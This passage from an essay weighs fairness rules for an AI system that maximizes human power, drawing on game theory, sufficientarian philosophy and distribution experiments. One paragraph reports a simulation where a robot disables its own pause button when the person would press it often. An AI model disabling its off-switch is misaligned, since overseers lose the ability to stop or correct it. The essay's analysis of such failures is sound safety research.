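Ana gains 3 bits, Ben misses out on 6, and the total falls by 3. Ben could respond by dropping to 1 bit, which would get him the place and leave him with 7 bits. Each of them would rather fall to 0 and get 6 bits of help than keep what they started with. If both fall to 0, one ends up with 6 bits and the other with 0.

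The soft minimum also favors the less powerful person when both would gain equally, so it creates the same temptation to give up power. Choosing actions at random, as Heitzig and Potham propose, weakens that temptation. In the simplest case, with β and the other settings at 1, Ana has a 21% chance of getting the place if she keeps her power and a 66% chance if she gives up 3 bits. Giving up the 3 bits lowers her expected power from about 6.3 bits to 6.0. With β = 2, it raises her expected power from about 5.4 bits to 6.8.

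The incentive also changes if the system can divide its help finely. Suppose it has 4 bits to share out. It raises Ben to 5 bits and then raises both him and Ana to 6, which engineers call water-filling. If Ana first throws away 3 bits, both end up with 4.5, and if she throws away 4, both end up with 4. She loses out because each bit she discards brings her only half a bit of extra help.

People can still gain by hiding power. If Ana keeps her 5 bits but appears to the system to have only 2, it gives her 2.5 bits of help and Ben 1.5. She ends up with 7.5 bits and he with 4.5.

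Ana gains nothing by destroying her power, but in a large population she also has little reason to protect it. If the system brings 100 people to the same level, losing one bit of her power lowers everyone's level, including hers, by only a hundredth of a bit.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, sets out Buchanan's game as follows, with the giver's payoff first and 4 as the best payoff.

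| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Giver helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Giver doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The giver does better by helping, whatever the recipient does, so the recipient works less and the giver gets 3 instead of 4. Buchanan called this the active version. In the passive version, the recipient, like Ana, acts first to get help that the giver would not otherwise give.

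Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces a person's own effort. In one example, a farming family that receives more than enough food to cover its shortfall cuts its work from four hours to two, but a family with spare land that receives a tractor and training works eight. In Philippine household data, Sescon finds that gifts and remittances generally replaced work, but were associated with more work among people who already worked a lot.

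Individual human power avoids part of the problem, because it counts what people could attain if they tried. Someone who could work but chooses not to has as much power as before, so a system that measures power well has no reason to send extra help. The problem remains when people let their power lapse, for example by not saving or not learning a skill. This is a form of what insurers call moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) shows that poor people may go without insurance because they expect charity to rescue them. A column on the policy site VoxEU describes a related argument by Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman that people who get benefits for as long as they are poor have less reason to invest in raising their income. The column also mentions benefit rules under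 which earning one more dollar costs a household much more than a dollar in benefits. Ana faces an extreme version of this, since she loses all 6 bits of help if she stays above Ben's 3 bits.

Buchanan's remedy was to refuse help now so that the recipient makes an effort later, which ProMarket describes as "strategic courage". *Altruism and Strategic Courage* finds that more altruistic givers are less likely to show this courage. A strict leximin system would be an extreme case of an altruistic giver. It could refuse to help the worst-off person only if it expected the refusal to raise the lowest power in the long run.

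*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* replies that there is no dilemma if the giver is altruistic enough, because no other outcome would then be better for one side without being worse for the other. That reply doesn't work for Ana and Ben, whose result of (8, 3) is wasteful because the system could have given Ana the place at the start and reached (11, 3).

### When does lying not pay?

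A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by giving it false information. Some rules that put the worst-off first have this property.

Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved that under leximin, no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members when people have yes-or-no preferences, meaning each possible assignment is either acceptable to a person or worthless. *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) extended the result to a California school district that had to share out spare classrooms among charter schools. Each school reports which sites it would accept and how many rooms it needs. A lottery then applies leximin to each school's chances of getting enough rooms at a site it accepts. A school that pretends to accept an unsuitable site may win rooms there, but it can't use them.

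Dominant resource fairness, a rule for sharing computers, is strategy-proof when people need resources in fixed proportions. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, explain the rule with an example that has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Suppose each copy of Ana's task needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each copy of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. Ana's dominant resource is memory, because a copy of her task uses 2/9 of the memory but only 1/9 of the processors, and Ben's is processors. The rule gives each person the same share of their dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible. Here it is two-thirds, so Ana can run three copies and Ben two. If Ana falsely claims to need 2 processors per copy, the rule gives her 4.5 processors but only 9 gigabytes, which is enough for 2.25 copies instead of three.

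Parkes and colleagues also show that these guarantees no longer hold when only complete copies are useful. In that case, no rule can be strategy-proof and efficient while also meeting either of two modest standards of fairness.

Kurokawa and colleagues list general conditions under which leximin is strategy-proof. Two of them matter for lying, and power can easily fail both:

- **The system must be able to mix any two allocations.** It can do this if its help is divisible. If not, it can use lotteries, provided it judges them by expected power. In the game with 6 indivisible bits, ex ante maximin would give Ana a one-third chance of the place, for an expected 7 bits each. Throwing away 3 bits would lower this to 5.5, so Ana would keep her power. This is a real advantage of ex ante maximin, though it doesn't outweigh that rule's willingness to leave half of humanity powerless by lottery.
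- **What people receive must be worth at least as much to them as it would be to someone with any other preferences they could have reported.** Power fails this test when people start out unequal. With 2.5 bits of help, a person who has 2 bits reaches 4.5, but a person who has 5 reaches 7.5. Someone with 5 bits can therefore gain by posing as someone with 2.

The rules for classrooms and computers avoid the second problem because they don't depend on what people already own, whereas a rule that puts the least powerful first has to take existing ownership into account.

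### Would the AI system see it coming?

Heitzig and Potham model human behavior in a way that lets people adapt to what the system has done in the past, though they don't assume that people work out the system's policy, which people can't observe, and respond optimally.

The system therefore forecasts gaming only if the model includes it. A model trained on behavior from before the system existed would probably treat Ana's loss as bad luck, and the system would count helping her as a success. With a better model, the system could predict that helping Ana will encourage others to copy her, and it would count their losses against helping her.

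The system could also announce in advance that it will ignore deliberate losses of power. Heitzig and Potham prove that their system does best by committing in advance, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. However, the proof covers only one perfectly rational person, and giving up power strategically requires at least two people competing for help.

### Keeping other people weak

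In a more dangerous version of the game, one person gives up someone else's power. Suppose a ruler's subjects have 2 bits of power each, and the same number of people in a neighboring country have 3 bits each. An AI system can send aid to only one country. The neighbors would gain 3 bits each from it. If the aid went to the ruler's country, he would seize nearly all of it, and his subjects would gain only a hundredth of a bit each.

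Under strict leximin, the aid still goes to the ruler, because his subjects have the least power and gain something from it. He also has a reason to keep their power below 3 bits, since the aid would otherwise go to the neighbors. Under the soft minimum with ξ = 1, the aid goes to the neighbors unless his subjects outnumber them by more than about 63 to 1.

The calculation assumes the system knows how much the ruler will take. Heitzig and Potham's measure averages over the goals other people might have, so it would underestimate theft by a ruler whose intentions are obvious to everyone else. They acknowledge that they have not studied people's ability to influence each other's power, and they call for game theory and experiments.

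Refusing aid to discourage the ruler would punish the people he mistreats, and he may not care. The situation is much closer to a ransom demand than to Buchanan's story about a recipient who won't work. Research on foreign aid also suggests that looking at one giver and one recipient is not enough. *Bureaucratic Altruism in International Transfers* argues that aid passing through large organizations to many different people can do harm beyond making recipients less self-reliant.

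### Giving up power and meaning it

Many people give up power without wanting help in return. A nun takes a vow of poverty, a protester chains herself to a tree, and a gambler asks casinos to ban her. An AI system that restored their options would defeat their purpose.

Suppose someone has 16 certain options, and one of them is a binding vow that would leave only two. Blocking the vow leaves 15 options, so the person's power falls only from 4 bits to about 3.9, whereas taking it would permanently reduce their power to 1 bit. A system that scores long-term power would tend to block the vow if the person seemed likely to take it. If the person took the vow anyway, a worst-off-first objective might make reversing it the system's top priority.

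Heitzig and Potham expect their system to ask for confirmation of an irreversible request but eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain what they requested. In their example, people make mistakes 10% of the time and the system asks them to confirm once. But the formal result assumes a system that gives no weight to the future, so it doesn't show that a system with a long horizon would obey.

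One way to tell whether people gave up power sincerely or strategically is to offer them help and let them decline it. The nun will decline, but Ana, who gave up her job to get the training place, will accept. This test doesn't work for the gambler, because a standing offer to lift her ban would undo it. For commitments like hers, the system should ask once whether the person is sure and then respect the answer.

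### Making the trick unprofitable

Responsibility-sensitive egalitarians, such as the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen, hold that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. A system that followed this principle would still count Ana as having 5 bits after she threw 3 away. It would help Ben, so she would have no reason to give up the 3 bits.

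The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that this approach abandons people who make bad choices, such as an uninsured driver who causes a crash. She also objected that it requires officials to make intrusive judgments about whether people are to blame for their own troubles. Both objections seem even stronger against an AI system, which would have to investigate millions of lives and would sometimes mistake depression or coercion for a free choice.

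Softening the penalty can lead people to destroy more power. Suppose the system ignores only half of what Ana throws away. She then has to discard just over 4 bits, instead of just over 2, before the system ranks her below Ben. She still ends up with almost 7 bits, more than the 5 she would have had otherwise, but she destroys about twice as much power to get there.

The system could instead set priorities using a fixed baseline, such as people's power on some past date. Nothing Ana did after that date could move her ahead of Ben. But the system would also ignore the losses of people who later become ill or lose their homes. Updating the baseline regularly would count those losses, but it would also let people give up power before the next measurement. The system could update the baseline only for losses that a person clearly didn't cause, although this would bring back some of the judgments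 about fault.

Verification can deter people from hiding power, but not from destroying it. In the game with 4 divisible bits, Ana gets 6 bits if she is honest and 7.5 if she hides 3. If she is caught and only loses the help, she is left with 5, so the system has to catch her more than 60% of the time for honesty to give her more bits on average. A harsher penalty would require fewer checks, but it would mean the system deliberately disempowers people. Checking what everyone can do also requires surveillance, which would give the system more power over them.

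The system could also offer help that only people who need it would want, and that nobody can resell. A ramp or a literacy course is of little use to someone who only pretends to need it, and a ruler can't easily confiscate a skill. Coate similarly recommends giving the poor insurance instead of money. The review *Transfers in Cash and In Kind* lists the Samaritan's dilemma among possible reasons for such help, but concludes that paternalism and givers' concern for what recipients consume explain existing programs better. Such help also gives people fewer options than money of the same value, which is a drawback when the aim is to increase their power.

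When the help can be divided into small pieces, dividing it has smaller drawbacks than any of these safeguards. It removes the reward for destroying power, and nobody has to judge Ana's motives. The system would then mainly need to check for hidden power.

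## Would a guaranteed minimum of power be better than maximizing the minimum?

An AI system that always helps whoever has the least power gives people a reason to become that person. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of power, called a power threshold, weakens this incentive. Suppose the threshold is 4 bits, equivalent to 16 options that are certain to work, and the system helps people below it only until they reach it. If Ana has 5 bits and throws them all away, she gets back only 4, so she does better to keep them. Someone with barely 4 bits still has little reason to protect them. A threshold also simplifies the system's task, because it only has to identify who has less than 4 bits rather than who has the least power.

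### How much is enough?

The view that justice requires everyone to have enough is called sufficientarianism. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended it in a 1987 essay about money. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) quotes his claim that if nobody fell short, it would be "of no moral consequence" if some people had more than others. For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. It would be dangerous for an AI system to use the first half of that definition, because making people content might be easier than giving them more power.

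The philosopher Roger Crisp tied the threshold to compassion. He saw no reason to give fine wine to 10 rich people rather than to 10,000 even richer ones just because the 10 had less. A compassionate observer cares especially about people who are badly off, not about everyone who has less than somebody else. Crisp therefore gives people below the threshold absolute priority over those above it, unless the benefit to them is trivial, and gives more weight to the worst-off among them. He gives no priority to anyone above the threshold. This fits the earlier doubt about leximin and the soft minimum, which both favor people with 20 bits over people with 21.

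Under Nussbaum's capability thresholds, people who fall short on even one of the ten capabilities suffer an injustice "no matter how high up they are on all the others", so a huge choice of consumer goods can't make up for having no say in politics. Elizabeth Anderson's standard is what people need to escape oppressive relationships and take part in a democracy as equals. Her standard probably suits human power best, because it starts from what people can do to one another.

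### Casal's objections

Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, restates a distinction from her influential 2007 article between two theses about sufficiency. The positive thesis is that everyone should have enough to avoid deprivation. The negative thesis is that no other principle of distribution, such as equality, matters beyond that.

Her first objection is to the negative thesis. In her example, a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort receives a very large donation, and its administrators arbitrarily spend all of it on luxuries for a few patients. That seems unfair, even though everyone has enough.

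The objection is even stronger for power. One patient's delicious meal doesn't harm the patient in the next bed, but a company owner who goes from 9 bits of power to 40 may be able to control people who still have 4. Timmer reports a reply by David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen, who think indifference to inequality is plausible once people are free from duress. An AI system could accept that reply only if it were sure that the inequality would never cause duress.

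Casal also finds it strange that people could "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever" as they cross the threshold. Timmer answers that other theories contain similar jumps, including Rawls's, which puts basic liberties strictly ahead of income. Defenders of leximin cannot press this objection, because under their rule someone with 2.000 bits has absolute priority over someone with 2.001 and loses it by gaining 0.002. A threshold produces one such jump, leximin can produce one wherever two people switch ranks, and the soft minimum produces none.

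It is also hard to say where the threshold should be. Casal notes that needs have a natural cut-off, since a person who has eaten enough doesn't need more food, but that a continuous scale of welfare or resources has none. Bits are a continuous scale too, so 4 bits is no more natural a threshold than 3.9. Timmer argues that a threshold can belong to a good theory of justice even if no fact about the world or human nature fixes it. A voting age of 18 is somewhat arbitrary, but a country still needs a voting age. This is a reasonable answer as long as people set the threshold, not the AI system that has to meet it.

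*How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007) reports Casal's 2007 conclusion that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. This seems right for power too, but it leaves open how an AI system should combine the three.

### Three objectives and five people

Designers could turn the idea of a threshold into at least three different objectives:

1. Maximize the number of people at or above the threshold.
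2. Minimize the total shortfall, which is the number of bits that people below the threshold lack, added together.
3. Maximize the sum of everyone's power, on condition that everyone reaches the threshold.

Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani quote a description of sufficientarianism that matches the first. The third resembles a rule that groups have often chosen in experiments on dividing income.

With a threshold of 4 bits, suppose an AI system has these four policies to choose from.

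| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Eva | Finn | Number with enough | Total shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 9 | 24 |

The first objective selects D, which leaves Ana with no choices at all. Helping someone raises this objective only if it brings them up to the threshold, and taking everything from someone already below the threshold doesn't lower it. The people furthest below are usually the hardest to bring up, so they are the first the system leaves without help. Even if some other policy gave Ana and Ben 3.9 bits each, the system would still choose D, because D gets Ben to 4.

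The second objective selects E. It counts partial progress for Ana, but it treats every missing bit alike, whoever lacks it. In a large population, this can also leave her with nothing. If 500 people each lack a hundredth of a bit, their combined shortfall is 5 bits and Ana's is at most 4, so a system that had to choose would make up their shortfall rather than hers.

The third objective has no solution, because none of the policies brings everyone to 4 bits. Now suppose two more policies become available. H gives the five people 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 bits, and I gives them 4, 4, 4, 4 and 12. The first two objectives rank H and I equally, since everyone has enough under both. The third selects I, because the sum is 28 under I and 24 under H. Someone who agrees with Casal about the hospital could replace the sum with the soft minimum, which selects H if ξ = 1.

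### When not everyone can reach the line

The third objective has no solution in any population that includes Dan, who is in an irreversible coma. Casal foresees this difficulty and writes of giving people "adequate protection" because nobody can secure enough for certain patients.

Designers therefore have to say in advance what the AI system should do when it can't meet the condition. If it dropped the condition and maximized the sum, it would choose G, which leaves Ana, Ben and Chloe with 0, 1 and 2 bits, even though the guarantee was meant to keep anyone from having too little power.

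One fallback is to apply leximin below the line. The system treats anyone with more than 4 bits as having exactly 4, then compares the sorted lists as usual. It would choose F, because the lowest power in F is 3 bits. But this brings back hypersensitivity. In the earlier example of a million people, one person has 2 bits, the rest have 9, and a policy would put everyone at 2.1 bits. Leximin below the line favors that policy, although it drops 999,999 people from 9 bits to below the line.

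A soft minimum with the same 4-bit cap works better. With ξ = 1, it chooses E over F, rejects the policy that puts everyone at 2.1 bits, and helps Ana instead of the 500 people who are each a hundredth of a bit short. It also gives no weight to the difference between 20 bits and 21. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on human power, and it needs a second rule for choosing among policies that give everyone enough.

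Measurement errors cause trouble for a strict guarantee, just as they do for maximin. Suppose 1,000 people all have 7 bits and the system's estimates have the same random errors as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The chance that at least one person will appear to have less than 4 bits is then about 74%. A system that treated the guarantee as absolute would often sacrifice other goals to fix a shortfall that didn't exist. A small apparent shortfall would have little effect on the capped soft minimum.

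### A limit on an AI system that works for someone else

Most AI assistants work for a particular person or company, and few users would want an assistant whose main goal was to help strangers. A guaranteed minimum of power can instead limit what an assistant may do for its user.

Heitzig and Potham sketch a limit of this kind in an appendix. The system pursues its user's goals, but may take an action only if it doesn't expect the action to lower humanity's aggregate power in the long run. If *s* is the present state and *s*′ is the state after the action, the condition is equivalent to

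𝔼[2^(−*L*(*s*′))] ≤ 2^(−η*P*(*s*)) / (1 − γ).

Here *P* is present aggregate power, *L* is long-term aggregate power, and γ is the system's discount factor. With η = ρ = 1, the left side is the discounted sum of the total penalties at every future step. The right side is what that sum would be if aggregate power stayed at today's level forever. For example, if today's total penalty is 1.25 and the discount is 1% per step, the right side is 125, and the system may do anything whose expected discounted penalties add up to at most 125.

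The condition protects the aggregate, not each person in it. Suppose a million people have 5 bits each and ξ = 1. An assistant could permanently reduce one of them to 0 bits if everyone else gained just 0.00005 bits each. The same danger made a plain sum of power unattractive.

It also allows severe temporary losses. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and a third has 2, so that the total penalty is 1.25. With one-year steps, the system could leave all three with no choices (0 bits) for ten years if they would have 2 bits each from then on.

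Two further problems come from using today's power as the benchmark:

- If human power is about to grow for other reasons, an assistant can use up some of that growth for its user without violating the condition.
- If power is about to fall because of a drought that the assistant can't prevent, every action may violate it, including the most helpful one. Heitzig and Potham warn that a similar requirement, that long-term power never decrease, may be impossible to meet.

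A separate condition for each person would fix the first of these failures, the sacrifice of individuals. Heitzig and Potham don't propose such a condition, but their alternative formula for individual lifetime power makes one easy to write down. But if the condition forbids lowering anyone's power at all, even a tiny loss to one person would rule out an action. An assistant could not take a tenth of a bit from someone with 9 bits to raise someone else from 0 to 5, and in a large population almost every action lowers somebody's power a little.

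A power threshold allows a compromise. The assistant must leave each bystander with at least

min(threshold, the bystander's power in the reference case).

If the reference case is the assistant doing nothing, this condition always has a solution, since doing nothing satisfies it. People above the threshold may lose some power but can't fall below it because of the assistant, and people already below it can't lose any. In the earlier hallway example, the bystander has 5 bits if the assistant waits, 4 if it partly blocks the hallway and 2 if it blocks it completely. An assistant that serves only the user would partly block the hallway if the threshold were 4 and wait if it were 5.

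The compromise doesn't require any assistant to raise anyone to the threshold, so somebody else must do that. It also works badly when many assistants act at once. If Ben has 5 bits and ten assistants each take away 0.3, each action alone would leave him with 4.7, but together they leave him with 2. To prevent gradual disempowerment, assistants would therefore have to share a limit on how much they may take from the same person.

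### What should the minimum contain?

A threshold in bits doesn't determine which choices a person keeps, so designers may prefer to guarantee particular powers, as Nussbaum does with capabilities. At least four powers are plausible candidates.

**An exit option** lets a person stop dealing with an AI system, an employer or an official and go elsewhere. The choice between staying and leaving is worth at most 1 bit, but having it also limits how badly the other side can treat the person. The person needs a usable alternative, however. For example, the right to stop using a benefits agency's AI system is worth little if no human at the agency can process a claim.

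**A veto over one's own affairs** covers matters such as medical treatment, religion and where to live. It resembles the minimal individual rights discussed earlier.

A vote has to be listed separately, because it adds so little measured power that a threshold in bits would not protect it.

An appeals process lets people challenge a decision in front of someone who can overturn it. An AI system that relies on its own model may assign almost no value to appeals, because it will predict that few of its decisions are wrong. The people who hear appeals therefore have to be independent of the system.

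A fifth item could be a way to pause the AI system. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can enable or disable its own pause button. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot generally keeps the button working only if the person would press it less than about 1 time in 11, so someone who often wanted to pause the robot would lose the ability to do so. An objective based on power alone therefore can't guarantee a pause button, and designers who want one must require it separately.

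A list also has a weakness, because its items can conflict. Timmer considers two people who each fall short on a different one of Nussbaum's capabilities. Nussbaum's theory gives both priority over someone who has enough of everything, but doesn't settle which of the two to help first. An AI system that had to choose between giving one person an exit option and giving another a right of appeal would need a further rule.

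### Should the threshold rise?

Some powers, such as a patient's right to refuse surgery, are worth the same however powerful other people become. The value of others depends on how much power other people have. A tenant's right to appeal an eviction, for example, is worth much less if the landlord has an AI system that can write hundreds of legal filings a day and the tenant has none.

A fixed threshold in bits would capture some of this, since the tenant's chances of keeping her home would fall. It would miss most of her dependence on a landlord who could evict her at will but doesn't. Pettit calls such dependence domination and counts it as a loss of freedom. He first proposed maximizing freedom and later proposed guaranteeing everyone enough of it. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Jonathan Peterson rejects maximizing freedom because it permits too little protection for vulnerable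 people. Whether someone has enough freedom from domination depends on how much power others have, so this kind of minimum must rise as others become stronger.

Cholewa proposes two thresholds in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*. One is fixed and objective, and the other changes with what is fair relative to other people. If we apply them to power, the fixed threshold could cover matters such as refusing surgery, and the changing one could cover votes, appeals and bargaining.

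The moving threshold needs a careful definition. If it were always 3 bits below the median person's power, an AI system could meet it by reducing the median. Letting the threshold rise but never fall would remove that incentive. If the threshold were instead tied to the most powerful person's power, one owner's rise from 9 bits to 40 would raise it beyond what almost anyone else could reach.

In that situation it may be easier to limit the owner's power than to raise everyone else's. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who believe in a minimum also have reasons to support an upper limit. An upper limit on every kind of power would also stop people from gaining options that harm nobody, so it makes more sense to limit only the power to control others. The AI system that enforces the guarantee would need the same limit, since it may be better placed than any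 landlord to take the guaranteed powers away.

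## Which rule do people choose when they decide for others?

Economists and psychologists have tested worst-off-first rules by asking people to divide money, imaginary drinks or the harvest in a computer game among themselves or among strangers. None of these studies asked people to divide power. The results conflict. Strict maximin was the least popular rule in the best-known study of group decisions, but it best described most people's choices in a study where they divided imaginary drinks.

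### Groups choosing a rule for income

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tried to recreate Rawls's veil of ignorance in a laboratory. They put university students in groups of five, at three sites in North America and one in Warsaw, and asked each group to agree on a rule for distributing income. In most of the experiments, the students knew that they would later be randomly assigned to income classes, which would determine their pay. The students studied four rules, took a test on them and then discussed them, usually for about 25 minutes. Nearly all groups had to adopt a rule by unanimous secret ballot. If a group couldn't agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

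A practice problem from the study lists four ways to distribute yearly household income across five classes. If the classes are the same size, each rule selects a different distribution.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
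| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 | Highest average with a floor of $13,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 | Highest floor (the difference principle) |

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 (78%) chose the highest average with a floor, and three of these also limited the gap between rich and poor. Ten chose the highest average with no conditions, seven limited the gap without setting a floor, and only one chose the difference principle. Another seven groups, all in Warsaw, failed to agree, but the researchers there ended the session at the first impasse. The North American groups that named a floor in dollars set it at about $10,900 on average, slightly above the study's poverty line of $10,000.

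This result is evidence against the idea that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose maximin. Most groups chose something close to maximizing the average while guaranteeing a social minimum, the alternative that Rawls had found hardest to argue against. But three features of the experiment make the result look more one-sided than it is.

The popular rule becomes maximin if its floor is set high enough. If a group demanded a higher floor than any distribution could provide, the researchers gave it the distribution with the highest floor. The groups had to choose without knowing which floors were possible, so some of the 63 may have ended up with the distribution that the difference principle would have selected.

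The booklet also gave students a harsh version of the difference principle, in which nobody's income could rise unless the poorest gained too. Leximin is more permissive, because it counts a gain to anyone as an improvement when the people worse off than them lose nothing.

Finally, many students objected to a high floor because it would weaken the incentive to work. Incentives matter for income because people have to produce it. They matter less when an AI system decides whose wheelchair ramp to build first, but they still matter, as the earlier example of Ana quitting her job shows.

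### Economics students and everyone else

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, asked 586 people in Berlin to choose one of three ways to pay small sums of money to a group of three. In most versions, the participants' own pay was the same under all three options, so they had no selfish reason to prefer one.

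In one game, the person choosing got 9 marks regardless and decided whether the other two got 21 and 3, 17 and 4, or 13 and 5. For each mark the poorest person gained, the richest lost four. Leximin picks the last option, however much the richest person loses. Of the 30 participants, 12 picked the largest total and 11 the highest minimum. In another game, the richest person lost only about 1.7 marks for each mark the poorest gained, and the split was still nearly even, at 27 to 25. It looks more like there were two kinds of participants than that they all shared one exchange rate.

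Across all the games, the total payment and the lowest payment both helped predict choices, while measures of inequality added little. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that people care about the total and the worst-off, and much less about equality itself.

However, all their participants came from introductory economics courses. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) repeated two of the games, again with money, and compared economics and business students with other people. In the second game, the person choosing always got 4 marks, the lowest amount, and decided whether the other two got 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. The table leaves out people who chose the middle option.

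| Participants | Chooser in the middle: largest total | Chooser in the middle: highest minimum | Chooser poorest: largest total | Chooser poorest: most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin | 40% | 37% | 60% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 66% | 23% | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 27% | 58% | 25% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 53% | 31% | 53% | 31% |
| Other people, Zurich | 38% | 48% | 33% | 52% |

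The difference is large and appeared in both cities. Political views had almost no effect on the Zurich participants' choices. Economics students may learn to value the total, or people who already value it may be more likely to study economics. Either way, a designer who polled only people with technical training could get a misleading picture of what the public wants.

Fehr and colleagues treat the game in which the chooser is poorest as a clean test of whether people value equality or the total, because the lowest payment is 4 marks in every option, so maximin ranks the options equally. But leximin also compares the second-lowest payments, which are 5, 6 and 7, and picks the most equal option. The non-economists' choices in this game therefore fit leximin just as well as they fit a dislike of inequality.

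A different game from Berlin does separate leximin from inequality aversion. The person choosing got 8 marks, and the other two people got 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. Leximin and the sum both select 16 and 5, which is better for both of the other people, while the two theories of inequality aversion that Engelmann and Strobel tested each select one of the other two options. Of 30 participants, 21 chose 16 and 5, and nine chose an option that left both of the other people poorer. Some of the nine may have made mistakes, but evidently some people do choose to level down.

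### Drinks, and an AI assistant

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, had assistive robots in mind, though their experiment was about imaginary drinks. Online participants played a hotel manager who had to serve one kind of drink to two guests. They saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks and made 20 such choices. One set of drinks looked like this:

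| Drink | One guest's enjoyment | Other guest's enjoyment | What it is best at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Equality |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Highest minimum |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | Largest total |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | Highest single score |

Gates and colleagues then calculated which of the four rules best fit each person's choices. Maximin fit best for 83% of the 36 people in the basic version. When a robot served the drinks, it fit best for between 63% and 83% of people, depending on what they knew about the guests. When participants had to imagine being one of the two guests, without knowing which, the share fell to 48%.

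In a further experiment, participants served two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Maximin described their choices better when applied to each guest's total enjoyment over all the drinks than when applied to each drink separately, so people seem to have let one guest do badly in one round and made up for it in another. Heitzig and Potham's alternative formula, which tolerates taking turns, matches these choices more closely than the main formula does.

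*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments closest to the design of an AI objective. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. In one version, the group members harvested trees in a computer game, and some had much better fields than others. The assistant could focus on the better fields, to increase the total harvest, or help the people with the worst fields.

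Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who knew. They also mentioned fairness more often and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their field. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics explained the difference. The study was about a harvest, but deciding whom an assistant should help is at least close to deciding whose power it should increase.

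### Why the answers differ

The most important difference between the studies is probably the options they offered. Frohlich and Oppenheimer included a rule with a floor, and nearly four-fifths of groups chose it. Weidinger and colleagues offered a choice between favoring the total and favoring the worst-off, so people who mainly wanted to protect everyone from a terrible result had to favor the worst-off.

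Gates and colleagues didn't test for a floor either, and a floor can lead to the same choice as maximin. If a participant rules out any drink that either guest would rate below 5 and then picks the remaining drink with the highest total rating, they would serve drink 2 in the example above, as would someone following maximin. With a cutoff of 4, they would serve drink 3. Some of the 83% may therefore have been using a rule much like the one that beat the difference principle 63 to 1.

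People's choices also depend on their own position. In the drinks study, Gates and colleagues found that people behind a veil favored the worst-off less than outsiders with nothing to gain did. Weidinger and colleagues, who studied AI assistants, found that people behind a veil favored the worst-off more than people who knew their own position and could vote for their own advantage did. The two results are compatible if outsiders care most about the worst-off, people behind a veil care somewhat less, and people who know they are well placed care least.

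A veil also invites people to gamble. One participant in the drinks study explained that "one of us might as well be very happy", which is close to Harsanyi's way of thinking. Outsiders talked more about fairness and balance. (Gates and colleagues found no significant difference across all their versions taken together, so this effect needs confirming.)

Small stakes are a weakness of all these experiments. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's practice rounds, each $10,000 of income was worth $1, so the extra $1,000 that distribution 4 gives the poorest class would have been worth ten cents. They tried raising the stakes by having 14 groups practice with lower floors and higher top incomes, and none of those groups adopted the difference principle. But no ethical experiment can threaten students with the intolerable outcomes that Rawls had in mind. The results show that people reject maximin when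 the worst outcome is a disappointing payment, a finding Rawls could have accepted.

Wording and framing also have some effect. Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave some groups a $40 credit and had them choose how to distribute losses from it. They expected this to draw attention to the worst-off, but none of these 22 groups chose the highest floor. Six chose the highest average, compared with only two of the 35 comparable groups that divided gains. When they removed every mention of justice from the instructions, four of six groups still chose a floor and the other two chose the highest average.

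*Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson 2015) used a thought experiment about distributing resources and found several of the biases that also affect choices about risk. These biases could affect any survey about AI, because a designer can describe the same policy as raising Ana from 2 bits to 3 or as taking a bit from everybody else.

### What popularity can tell a designer

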